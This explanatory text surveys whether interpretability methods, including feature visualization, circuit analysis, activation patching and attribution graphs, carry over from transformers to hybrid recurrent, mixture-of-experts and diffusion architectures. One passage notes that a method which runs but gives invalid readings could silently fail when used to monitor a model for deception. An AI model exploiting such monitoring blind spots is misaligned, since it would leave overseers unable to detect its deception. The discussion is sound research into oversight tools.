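# Whether interpretability methods carry over between neural network architectures

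## Interpretability methods, network architectures, and what it means for a method to carry over

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. Researchers record the numbers a network computes between input and output, and try to work out what those numbers stand for and how they lead to the result. The branch that goes furthest, mechanistic interpretability, tries to recover the steps of the computation itself, somewhat as an engineer might reconstruct a program from its compiled code.

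All of these methods depend to some degree on the network's architecture, which is the plan, fixed before training, for which operations the network has and how they connect. Developers switch architectures when another is cheaper or works better, and they are doing so now. If AI systems move to a new architecture, how much of today's interpretability work will still be useful?

Researchers have faced this question before. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, starts the modern history of interpretability with image-recognition networks. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus found that early layers of one such network detected edges and that deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. A year later Karpathy and colleagues studied a different kind of network, which reads text in sequence, and found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks,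 brackets and line length. Work on today's language models came later.

### Neurons, activations, features and circuits

A neural network computes its output through many simple arithmetic steps. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in a set of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum (a common one turns negative values into zero). Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its outputs to later ones. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error on examples. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, people need interpretability methods to understand how the network works.

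The weights are fixed after training, but the activations, the numbers the network computes internally, change with the input. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, or vector, which one can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curved edge in a photograph or the fact that a sentence is in French. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, so researchers often identify a feature with a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of many neurons) rather than with a single neuron. A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries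 out an identifiable computation, such as combining several edge detectors into a corner detector.

Designers choose the architecture. Features and circuits are what training makes of it, and nobody can read them off the plan.

### Four families of architecture

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter applies the same weights at every position and produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Pooling layers shrink these maps, so neurons in later layers respond to larger regions of the image.

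A transformer, the standard design for language models, works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It keeps one running vector for each token position, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. The final vector is therefore the sum x_final = x_0 + f_1 + f_2 + … + f_L, where x_0 is the token's starting vector and f_i is the contribution of layer i. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions using weights computed for each token, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each position separately. Since attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation attention requires.

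A recurrent model reads its input in order and carries a memory of fixed size, the recurrent state, which it updates at each token. State-space models such as Mamba are the modern form. Their core is one line:

h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t

Here x_t is the input at token t, h_t is the state after that token, A_t determines how much of the old state is kept, and B_t determines what the new token adds. Older recurrent networks wrapped this update in a nonlinear function. Leaving that function out makes the update linear in the state, which allows training in parallel. In Mamba, A_t and B_t depend on the current token, so the model can keep some information and drop the rest. When the model reaches the five-hundredth token, anything it retains about the fifth is stored in h, mixed with information about other tokens.

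A mixture-of-experts model instead replaces the single feed-forward layer with many small ones, called experts. A router sends each token to a few experts and combines their outputs. Barez and colleagues give a range of 8 to 256 or more experts per layer. The rest of the network can stay the same, so designers can pair experts with attention, recurrence or both.

### Hybrid models in current use

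Qwen3.5, a model family that the Chinese company Alibaba released in early 2026, has both. Its weights are open, so anyone can download and study them. According to Alibaba's model card, the version with 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, mostly weights) has 40 layers in ten identical blocks. Each block has three recurrent layers, of a type called Gated DeltaNet, followed by one attention layer. Every layer also contains a mixture-of-experts part with 256 experts. Each token passes through eight experts that the router picks and one that all tokens share. Processing each token uses about 3 billion parameters.

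Gated DeltaNet fits the one-line update above. Its state is a matrix that works like a small lookup table, in which the layer stores value vectors under key vectors. The factor on the old state is A_t = α_t(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ), where I is the identity matrix, k_t is a key of length one, and α_t and β_t are numbers between 0 and 1. The layer computes k_t, α_t and β_t from the current token. Multiplying by α_t weakens everything in the state. The factor in parentheses erases what was stored under k_t, completely if β_t is 1, and the layer then writes a new value in its place. Gated DeltaNet is attractive for its efficiency. NVIDIA's *New Open Source Qwen3-Next Models Preview Hybrid MoE Architecture*, which presents the forerunner of Qwen3.5, explains that memory use and computation grow almost in proportion to the length of the text.

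The three-to-one layout does not depend on model size or on the use of experts. Qwen's model card lists it for the 60 layers of the 397-billion-parameter version, and it also appears in a 4-billion-parameter version for which Qwen lists ordinary feed-forward layers rather than experts. LMSYS (2026), which develops a widely used program for running language models, reports that Alibaba kept the hybrid design from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8.

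Other developers have made similar changes. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the model has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention, a close relative of Gated DeltaNet, and 24 layers of attention. K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps the 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers. In the other 24, each token now attends to at most 2,048 positions chosen by a learned indexer, rather than to all the preceding text as in K3.

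The latest designs also alter the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs, and this may matter more for interpretability than the changes to attention. Qwen3.5 replaced most of the attention but kept the running sum. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that each layer in Kimi K3 draws on earlier layers with learned weights, whereas a standard transformer sums them all equally. Alibaba's newest open model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on 4 December 2026, has four parallel tracks between its layers instead of a single stream, according to Kellogg (2026) in *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B*. Kellogg also describes a table of another 20.5 billion parameters from which the model fetches stored vectors for short runs of tokens. A learned gate on each track sets how much of these vectors to add. A researcher who wants "the activation at layer 2" must now decide which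 track, or which mixture of tracks, to use.

Not every release points towards recurrence. MiniMax, a company in Shanghai, unveiled its M4 model on 3 December 2026. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) attributes the model's efficiency to a mixture of experts and a new attention mechanism that cuts the stored data about earlier tokens to a quarter. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, runs its middle twelve layers three times, so it stores 24 layers but applies 48 in sequence.

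Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models, whose layer plans anyone can check, so we can infer little from it about closed models. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen4-Max, is available only as a paid service, and TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) could report only that the company had changed attention, residual connections and embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input). Hybrids are clearly in serious use, but their share of all deployed AI is unknown.

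### Running, being valid, and finding the same thing again

People who ask whether interpretability "carries over" may be asking whether a method can be run on a new architecture, whether its results there are valid, or whether what researchers learned about the old networks is also true of the new ones. People arguing about the future of the field often switch between these meanings.

Whether a method runs depends mostly on definitions and software. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations, needs only activations and labels, so it will run on any network. Researchers cannot read an attention pattern from a Gated DeltaNet layer, which never computes one, unless they first derive a substitute from the layer's equations.

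Validity is harder to establish, because a method can run on a network and still give poor readings. One example is the logit lens, which feeds an intermediate activation straight into the network's output stage to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) studies a language model that drafts many tokens at once and refines them over repeated denoising steps. The network is mostly a standard transformer, so researchers can apply the lens to it, and the paper says that many standard tools should apply directly. However, it reports difficulty getting the lens to work well on intermediate layers between denoising steps, and leaves the reason as an open question. The paper mentions this in a list of future work and gives no measurements, and a better version of the lens might fix the problem.

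Researchers usually test whether a method's results are valid by intervening on the network. If a method identifies a direction as the feature for French, adding that direction to the activations should push the output towards French, and adding a random direction of the same size should not. Researchers have to repeat this test on each new architecture, because a method that passes on transformers may fail on others.

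Whether a finding recurs in another architecture depends a good deal on how it is worded. Researchers found that transformers contain induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. A purely recurrent model has no attention heads, so a finding worded in terms of them cannot recur there. A broader claim, that language models continue a repeated sequence by retrieving what came after the earlier occurrence, could also be true of a recurrent model, which might do this with other parts. Only a valid method could establish whether it does.

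A method can therefore carry over even when an earlier finding does not, as when a sound technique shows that a state-space model solves some task in its own way. Researchers can approach each new model with a list of things to look for if findings recur, but they have only good tools to start with if just the methods carry over. The dangerous case is a method that runs but is not valid, particularly if a developer relies on it to monitor a model for deception, because the output may show no sign of the failure.

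### What each method needs from a network

Feature visualization adjusts an input image step by step until a chosen neuron responds strongly. The steps follow gradients, which measure how a small change in each pixel would change the neuron's response. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run to see how the output changes.

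In the table, a "computation graph" is the set of operations a network carries out on an input and the connections between them. A "forward pass" is one run of the network from input to output.

| Requirement | Methods that rest on it | Where it is absent, altered or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients to a continuous input | Feature visualization | Language models, whose input is discrete tokens |
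| Meaningful single neurons | Describing neurons one at a time | Networks with many polysemantic neurons |
| An additive residual stream | Logit lens; crediting each layer with its share | Kimi K3 and Qwen4 |
| Attention patterns | Sorting attention heads by what they attend to | Convolutional and recurrent layers |
| Linear features | Linear probes, steering vectors, sparse autoencoders | Uncertain everywhere: training decides, not the plan |
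| A fixed computation graph | Activation patching, circuit discovery | Mixture-of-experts layers |
| One forward pass per output | Treating the next token as the model's answer | Diffusion models |

Researchers can check most of these requirements against a network's published architecture before running any experiments. The exceptions are meaningful neurons and linear features, which arise from training, so researchers have to establish that they exist in each kind of model.

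By the criteria in the table, Qwen3.5 departs moderately from the transformer. Three quarters of its layers lack ordinary attention patterns, and its computation graph varies with the routing, but it keeps the additive stream and produces each token in one pass. Qwen4 also alters the additive stream.

### How far the field depends on transformers

In section 14.7 of their survey, Barez and colleagues judge that researchers developed and tested current interpretability methods "predominantly" on transformer language models that generate one token at a time. They think the field's broad aims are largely independent of architecture, but its standard methods and best-known studies are not. Even circuit analysis, which began on a convolutional network, now takes forms that do not transfer directly back to convolutional networks.

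This is a judgement about where researchers have looked, and a survey of the literature is good evidence for that. It is much weaker evidence that the methods would fail elsewhere, which the survey does not claim. For state-space and recurrent models, the survey mostly lists questions that transformer studies never had to answer: how the state stores and updates information, whether superposition occurs there, and how to trace a cause through a long series of updates. For diffusion models, the difficulty starts with choosing what to measure. Many studies use the predicted next token to tell what a model is doing (a "yes" or a "no" to a harmful request, say), but a model that fills in many positions at a time has no single next token to use.

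The survey's most concrete concern is about mixture-of-experts models, which are already common. Patching an activation in one layer may change which experts the router selects in later layers. The patch still runs, but the researcher cannot easily tell how much of the resulting change in the output came from the patched information and how much from the new choice of experts. The many possible paths through the experts also make the search for circuits longer.

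Barez and colleagues note that researchers have adapted steering vectors, knowledge editing (changing a stored fact by altering weights), an improved logit lens and some tests of circuits to state-space models or to models that combine vision and language, "with varying success". They also cite early theoretical work suggesting that several findings from transformers reflect more general properties of neural networks. They leave open how much of the field's knowledge is specific to transformers and how much applies to neural networks in general.

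## Feature visualization: from image models to language models

Feature visualization looks for the input that would make some part of a network respond most strongly. For image networks, researchers construct this input from random noise. This requires changing the input by tiny amounts, which is possible with pixels but not with words.

### Building an image from noise

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, worked on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. The researcher picks a target, which may be one neuron or a whole channel (the map that one filter produces across the image), and feeds in an image of random noise. Following the gradient, the researcher shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times. In symbols, the aim is to find

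x* = argmax_x [a(x) − λR(x)]

where x is the image, a(x) is the target's activation, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Without a restraint of this kind, the procedure mostly produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron but doesn't resemble a photograph. Olah and colleagues do not fully understand why, but they trace much of the noise to two parts of the architecture, pooling and filters that skip positions, which both leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

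The simplest remedy penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, though this also discourages real edges. Another is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up. Researchers can also restrict the search to images that a separate generative model can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell what came from the network under study and what came from the generator. Olah and colleagues also changed the coordinates of the search, adjusting spatial frequencies and decorrelated colours rather than raw pixels, which left much less noise. The shifts and the new coordinates have the effect of a penalty without adding a penalty term to the formula. Their default recipe ran for 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees.

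Olah and colleagues argue that optimizing an image isolates what a neuron responds to better than finding the photographs that activate it most, because a photograph also contains whatever usually appears beside that feature, while optimization adds only what raises the activation. The drawback is that each run yields only one extreme image. For one GoogLeNet neuron, a single run produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they optimized several images together and rewarded differences between them, some images had no eyes, and fur texture became the better interpretation. They then checked this interpretation against photographs, and one that activated the neuron showed a spoon with a fur-like texture.

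### Photographs did better with human readers

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much feature visualizations help people predict what activates a channel. Participants saw reference images for one channel of GoogLeNet and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In the first experiment, with ten participants, they chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with photographs that strongly activated the channel, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment, with 23 participants, replicated the advantage of photographs, and experts did no better than lay people. Channels hand-picked for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than random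 ones.

The synthetic images clearly carry information, but the photographs, which were meant as the baseline, helped participants more. The test somewhat favours photographs because the new images came from the same collection. Participants could match similar pictures, and a feature that merely accompanies the real cause would still have helped them choose correctly. Olah and colleagues claim that the main advantage of optimization is that it separates causes from such features, which this experiment does not measure. Still, the result suggests that photographs are more useful for predicting how a network will respond to ordinary images.

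Borowski and colleagues also caution that an image that maximises a neuron's activation may leave out features that bring the neuron to only 70% of its maximum. They add that optimisation without constraints produces noise, so the images are legible partly because of the constraints researchers choose.

### Words have no small steps

A pixel can pass gradually from green to red. No token lies halfway between "green" and "red".

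A language model converts each token into an embedding, whose entries can vary continuously, so researchers can optimise it by following a gradient. However, the resulting embedding may not match any real word. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) optimised embeddings directly and found that their average cosine similarity to the nearest real word was 0.24, where 1 means the same direction. When they replaced the optimised embeddings with the nearest words, the activations were weaker than those produced by the best phrases from an ordinary text collection.

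This obstacle comes from the input rather than the architecture. It affects recurrent language models as much as transformer language models. In principle, it should not affect a transformer that takes images as input, although remedies devised for convolutional networks might need changing.

Poerner and colleagues' solution was to let each position hold a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary, and to force the mixture gradually towards a single word. The weights are

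p = softmax[(log q + g) / τ]

where q is the current probability of each word, g is random noise and τ is a "temperature". The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. At a high temperature the weights are spread out, and as τ falls nearly all the weight lands on one word.

They tried this on a small recurrent network trained on 566,435 image captions, and it beat a search through the captions in all four comparisons. For a neuron that predicts the word "race", the best caption fragment, "finish line at a horse", gave an activation of 9.45, while the optimised string "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" gave 13.32 (the misspelling comes from the model's own dictionary). The optimised string is gibberish, but unlike the caption fragment, it shows that the neuron also responds to motorbikes.

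The same technique gave mostly poor results on BERT, a much larger transformer that Google published in 2018. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) began each run from one of the ten sentences that most activated the neuron, so the technique should have raised the activation further. They could not reliably get back even to the starting activation. Changing a single word worked more often than changing a whole sentence, but not always.

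Bäuerle and Wexler examined individual runs to find out why. In one, the best word for the position was "hands", but the mixture gave it a low weight early on, and the falling temperature then ruled it out. In another, "for" activated the neuron strongly, but the words with the most similar embeddings did not. The second failure is more serious because a gradient can only lead to a peak that has some slope around it. The technique could still recover much of a sentence from the activations of an entire layer, particularly an early one, so it was not simply broken.

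The neurons themselves may be part of the problem. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons Using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel and colleagues (2023) simplified the task to single-word inputs and ran it on a random tenth of 9,216 neuron positions. They concluded that individual neurons do not represent clear-cut units such as words. If a neuron is polysemantic, there may be no clear-cut input for any procedure to find.

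### Swapping real tokens

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, dropped the mixtures and kept real tokens throughout. Their objective has the same shape as the one for images:

L_λ(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σ H(m(t_≤i), t_(i+1))

Here t is a prompt of n tokens and f(t) is the activation. H, the cross-entropy, measures how improbable each token is under the language model m, given the tokens before it, so the penalty rises as the text becomes less fluent.

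At each step, the algorithm uses the gradient to shortlist 512 replacement tokens for every position, rather than to change the input directly as with images. It makes copies of the prompt with one random swap each, runs the model on all of them and keeps the best. It does this for eight values of λ at once, so that the researcher can choose afterwards between readable prompts and strongly activating ones.

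Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron in the open language model Pythia-12B that responds to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". Their search for prompts that activate the neuron also found the typo "exmaple" and doubled phrases such as "i.e. for example", which rarely occur in ordinary text. Prompts from the search that were about as fluent as normal writing produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the strongest examples from 500 million tokens of text.

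That was a favourable case. Sixty runs on this neuron, from different random starts, reached maximum activations between 2.4 and 10.2, so a single run is unreliable. At activations below 5, the neuron also responded to many things other than examples. Another neuron, in layer 3, was still hard to interpret even though optimization reached higher activations than the dataset text did. When Thompson and colleagues used random directions in the residual stream as targets, searching a dataset did slightly better than optimization restricted to fluent prompts.

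### Looking through data instead

Most language-model researchers run the model on a large body of text, record the activations and list the passages that activate each unit most. This is simpler than optimization, and one pass covers thousands of units, whereas optimization needs a separate run for each. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) report in *ADAPT* that each optimization run takes about 80 seconds on one graphics processor. At that rate, a dictionary of 16,000 features from a single layer would take about 15 days.

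People cannot read that many lists, so researchers have another language model write a short description of each. These descriptions can differ depending on the model. On Neuronpedia, a public website of features, GPT-3.5 Turbo described one GPT-2 feature as marking instances of the word "dream", while GPT-4o mini described it as covering words related to "dream" or "scream". Testing whether the feature activates on a sentence containing "scream" would help to decide between them.

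A list of top examples can mislead even before anyone describes it, because a neuron may seem to represent a different concept in each dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT and took the final-layer vector that represents each sentence. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and its top sentences from novels described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

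Two annotators then judged lists of ten sentences without knowing which lists were top examples. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists from neurons, against 14% of the lists of random sentences, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average across the datasets. Lists of top examples for random directions in activation space contained patterns about as often (82%) as lists from neurons.

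Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of BERT's activation space, where each dataset occupies its own region and similar sentences lie close together within it. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be close together and resemble one another, whether or not the network uses that direction to represent anything. They fully tested only the last layer and looked informally at two earlier ones.

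The obvious defence against this illusion is to use more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that this works for its neurons that promote one particular next token, because their top prompts came from at least two parts of a mixed collection. It acknowledges that the illusion could still arise for a neuron that activates most strongly on only one kind of writing. More varied text also doesn't solve the problem of random directions, for which researchers still have to test the description by intervening on the unit.

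### Which part carried over

Optimised prompts have since proved useful for checking the lists. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested 205 features that sparse autoencoders had found in two language models. Where Thompson and colleagues' algorithm produced reasonably fluent text, its prompts activated 95% of the features more strongly than the strongest dataset example did. GPT-4o, which wrote prompts after seeing the top examples and the automated description, managed this on only 17%. One feature responded mostly to the number "1", but GPT-4o followed a misleading description of it. Another feature's top examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but prompts about famous people from the past activated it more strongly.

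The smooth climb along the gradient has not carried over to language models. Cardoso and colleagues examined the token swaps that raised a feature's activation and found that the gradient had ranked them almost at random within its shortlist, although the biggest gains came disproportionately from near the top. Their own method finds starting prompts without gradients, by trying continuations to which the model assigns high probability. It then alternates between swaps guided by the gradient and swaps drawn from the model's predictions. On 486 features, it beat purely gradient-guided swapping 70% of the time.

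Cardoso and colleagues also doubt that fluency matters much. When three raters scored prompts for 60 features, a fluency penalty did not significantly improve how interpretable the prompts seemed, while prompts that activated a feature more strongly tended to score higher. Graham and colleagues had found that the fluent method did far better than plain gradient-guided swapping, but they counted only fluent outputs. Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activation and found that plain swapping scored higher on 63% of features. The ratings deserve some caution because one rater was an author and all three could see the feature's explanation and top examples, so they only had to recognise a known pattern in a prompt, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

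The question and the idea of trading off activation against naturalness carried over to language models, but researchers had to replace the procedure that made feature visualization work on images. The replacements should be fairly easy to apply to the next architecture because neither needs attention layers. Collecting top examples requires only activations and text. Swapping tokens also requires gradients, which any network trained by gradient descent provides. A researcher with a new recurrent model could start using both methods immediately, but would still have to decide which of the model's internal values to study.

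## Circuit analysis: from vision neurons to transformer attention heads

Feature visualization and lists of top examples suggest what a neuron responds to, but not how the network computes that response. Circuit analysis tries to explain the computation by studying the connections between features. Researchers began by studying the weights of an image network, and had to rebuild much of the method for transformers.

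### Reading a curve detector from its weights

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made three claims about neural networks. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions in activation space. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously. The third, known as universality, is that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. The paper called all three speculative and compared them to the three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

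Their main examples come from GoogLeNet, the same image network as in the feature visualization work. One of its early layers contains a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each of these neurons to each earlier, simpler curve detector. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the grid has large positive weights along an arc and small negative or zero weights around it. The later neuron therefore responds most when the simpler detector finds a short piece of curve at every point along the arc. Simpler detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit it at every point. The pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation from one neuron in the family to the next.

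Olah and colleagues checked this account in several ways. When they rotated photographs that activated one detector, its response faded and the next detector in the family responded instead. They also built curve detectors by setting all the weights by hand according to their explanation, and these behaved much like the originals. This is unusually strong evidence, because they probably could not have reproduced the behaviour if they had misread the weights. However, they do not understand the role of many smaller weights, and the 5 × 5 grids combine two sets of weights while ignoring a nonlinear step between them.

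"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" gives much less evidence for universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks, than for its other claims, and describes that evidence as anecdotal. It reports curve detectors in AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but all four are convolutional networks that classify images.

### Why one neuron can have several meanings

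A later layer of GoogLeNet has a neuron that detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its field of view with windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron because the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are called polysemantic, and they make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them could represent any of 25 connections.

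Olah and colleagues explain this by superposition. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more than n features. These features interfere with each other somewhat, but the interference does little harm if they rarely occur together.

Suppose a network has to store three features in two neurons. It can assign them directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the dot products are 1, −½ and −½, so the layer recovers 1, 0 and 0 exactly. If the first two are active, each with strength 1, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so the layer recovers both at half their strength.

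The pressure to share space is greater in language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, note that a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and those neurons can affect later layers only through the stream. The stream's individual entries have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get exactly the same behaviour.

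Elhage and colleagues had little success interpreting neurons in feed-forward layers and mostly left those layers out, although they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They suspected superposition made the neurons hard to interpret. Their follow-up, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), demonstrated superposition in toy networks, which shows that it can happen but not how much of a large model's behaviour it explains.

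### Splitting an attention head in two

Attention was the other obstacle. How much information a transformer passes from one token position to another depends on the text, whereas the weights connecting two neurons in a convolutional network are the same for every image. So nobody can work out a transformer's connections from its weights alone.

Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers with at most two layers and only attention heads. They rewrote each head's calculation so that the part that varies with the text was separate from the fixed weights. The output of a head at position i is

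h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at position j and A_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. W_OV, the output-value or OV matrix, determines what the head copies from a position it attends to. A second matrix, the query-key or QK matrix, determines where it attends:

A_ij = softmax_j(x_iᵀ W_QK x_j)

Both matrices are fixed after training, so researchers can study them as they studied the curve detector's weights. They can also run the model once, record the attention shares, and hold those shares fixed in a second run. Apart from a normalization step, an attention-only model is then linear, so its output is a sum of contributions from separate paths. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, multiplying one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights shows how strongly the two are connected, even if they are many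 layers apart.

In a one-layer model, the QK and OV matrices give readable rules. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", a head may raise the probability of "mind". The matrices also explain some errors. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the QK matrix relates the earlier word only to the current one and the OV matrix relates it only to the next. However, there are too many rules for anyone to read them all. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the expanded OV matrix for one head has about 2.5 billion entries.

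### How an induction head works

A transformer with two layers can use a more powerful method. For example, after the sequence "lamp seven blue lamp", a model that continues the repetition should predict "seven".

1. In the first layer, a head attends from each token to the one before it. At "seven", it adds information about "lamp" to the residual stream, so the vector there now represents both "seven" and the fact that "lamp" came before it.
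2. In the second layer, an induction head at the second "lamp" compares the current token with the predecessor recorded at each earlier position. The best match is at "seven".
3. The induction head attends to "seven", and its OV matrix raises the probability that "seven" comes next.

The induction head's attention score between positions i and j includes the term x_iᵀ W_QK W′_OV x_(j−1), where x is a token's starting vector and W′_OV belongs to the first-layer head. This term is large when the token at position j−1 matches the token at position i. If the current token has not appeared before, the induction head attends to the first position in the text and has almost no effect.

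To test whether the heads really do this, Elhage and colleagues used a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, because many word pairs in ordinary text are common enough to predict without looking back. The heads still attended to the right positions, which is good evidence for the explanation. The researchers later corrected a programming error in one diagram and found that two of the induction heads also used information from a head that attends to several recent tokens, so even in this small model the circuit is more complicated than the three-step description.

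They also reported that large models form many induction heads from the same basic parts. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues followed up by studying how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to improve its predictions using earlier text. Other researchers have reproduced the general results. The evidence that these heads exist is more direct than the evidence for how much they contribute to in-context learning, since a model may use earlier text in many ways that do not involve repetition.

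An attention pattern can also be misleading on its own. An induction head's pattern shows which token it copies, but explaining why it attends to that token requires examining the first-layer head.

### Activation patching and the indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which makes it impractical to read every path from the weights. Researchers find the parts that matter with activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and copy one activation at a time from the first run into the second. If the second output moves towards the answer to the first prompt, that activation carries relevant information. Path patching is more precise, changing only what one component passes to another.

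Wang and colleagues used these methods to find how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) repeats the procedure on fine-tuned versions of the model and gives the example "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". The right answer is "Rebecca", the name that appears only once. Researchers measure performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Rebecca" minus its score for "Mark", before softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

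The circuit finds the answer by elimination. At the second "Mark", duplicate-token heads attend to the first and detect the repetition. Induction heads also detect it, with the help of heads that copy information from the previous token. S-inhibition heads then pass information about the repetition to the end of the sentence, where they make the name-mover heads less likely to attend to "Mark". The name-mover heads attend to "Rebecca" instead and copy it to the output.

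Two other types of head fit this simple account less well. Negative name-movers lower the score for the correct name. Backup name-movers do little until researchers disable the ordinary name-movers, and then take over their function. This compensation can make a disabled component seem less important than it is.

On average, the logit difference of GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification was 0.46 lower than the full model's. The circuit therefore achieved 87% of the model's performance, leaving the rest unexplained, and the researchers analysed it only on a narrow range of sentences. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained small transformers on a symbolic version of the task and found that two attention heads in a single layer were enough. Much of GPT-2's circuit may therefore reflect its training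 on all kinds of text rather than the demands of the task, though the symbolic version is also simpler, which may explain part of the difference.

The circuit can also change when the architecture stays the same. When Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on these sentences for three passes through the data, its logit difference rose to 11.56. They found a new circuit that reached 11.50, while the original set of heads, run in the fine-tuned model, scored 2.2 lower. One head had changed from a backup name-mover into an ordinary one. The fine-tuned model still used the same kinds of steps, so a description of those steps remained accurate even though the original list of heads was out of date.

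Patching requires only a pair of comparable inputs, a measurable output and activations that researchers can replace, so they could later try the same task on Mamba. The seven types of attention head in GPT-2's circuit are much more specific to transformers.

### Attribution graphs

An attention head often does several unrelated jobs, so newer work uses smaller units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the feed-forward layers of a transformer with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to reproduce what a feed-forward layer does to its input, using only a few active features at a time. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

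ŷ_ℓ = Σ_(k≤ℓ) W_(k→ℓ) a_k

Here a_k holds the activations of the features at layer k, W_(k→ℓ) holds their effects on layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ is the estimate of the original layer's output. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, and the substitute model built from it predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, on which the original model was at least 80% confident.

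To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back so the output matches the original model's exactly. They also hold the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed at their values from that prompt. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows leading from the prompt to the output. For "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has three main paths. Each starts at one of the last three words of the name and runs through features for saying that word's first letter.

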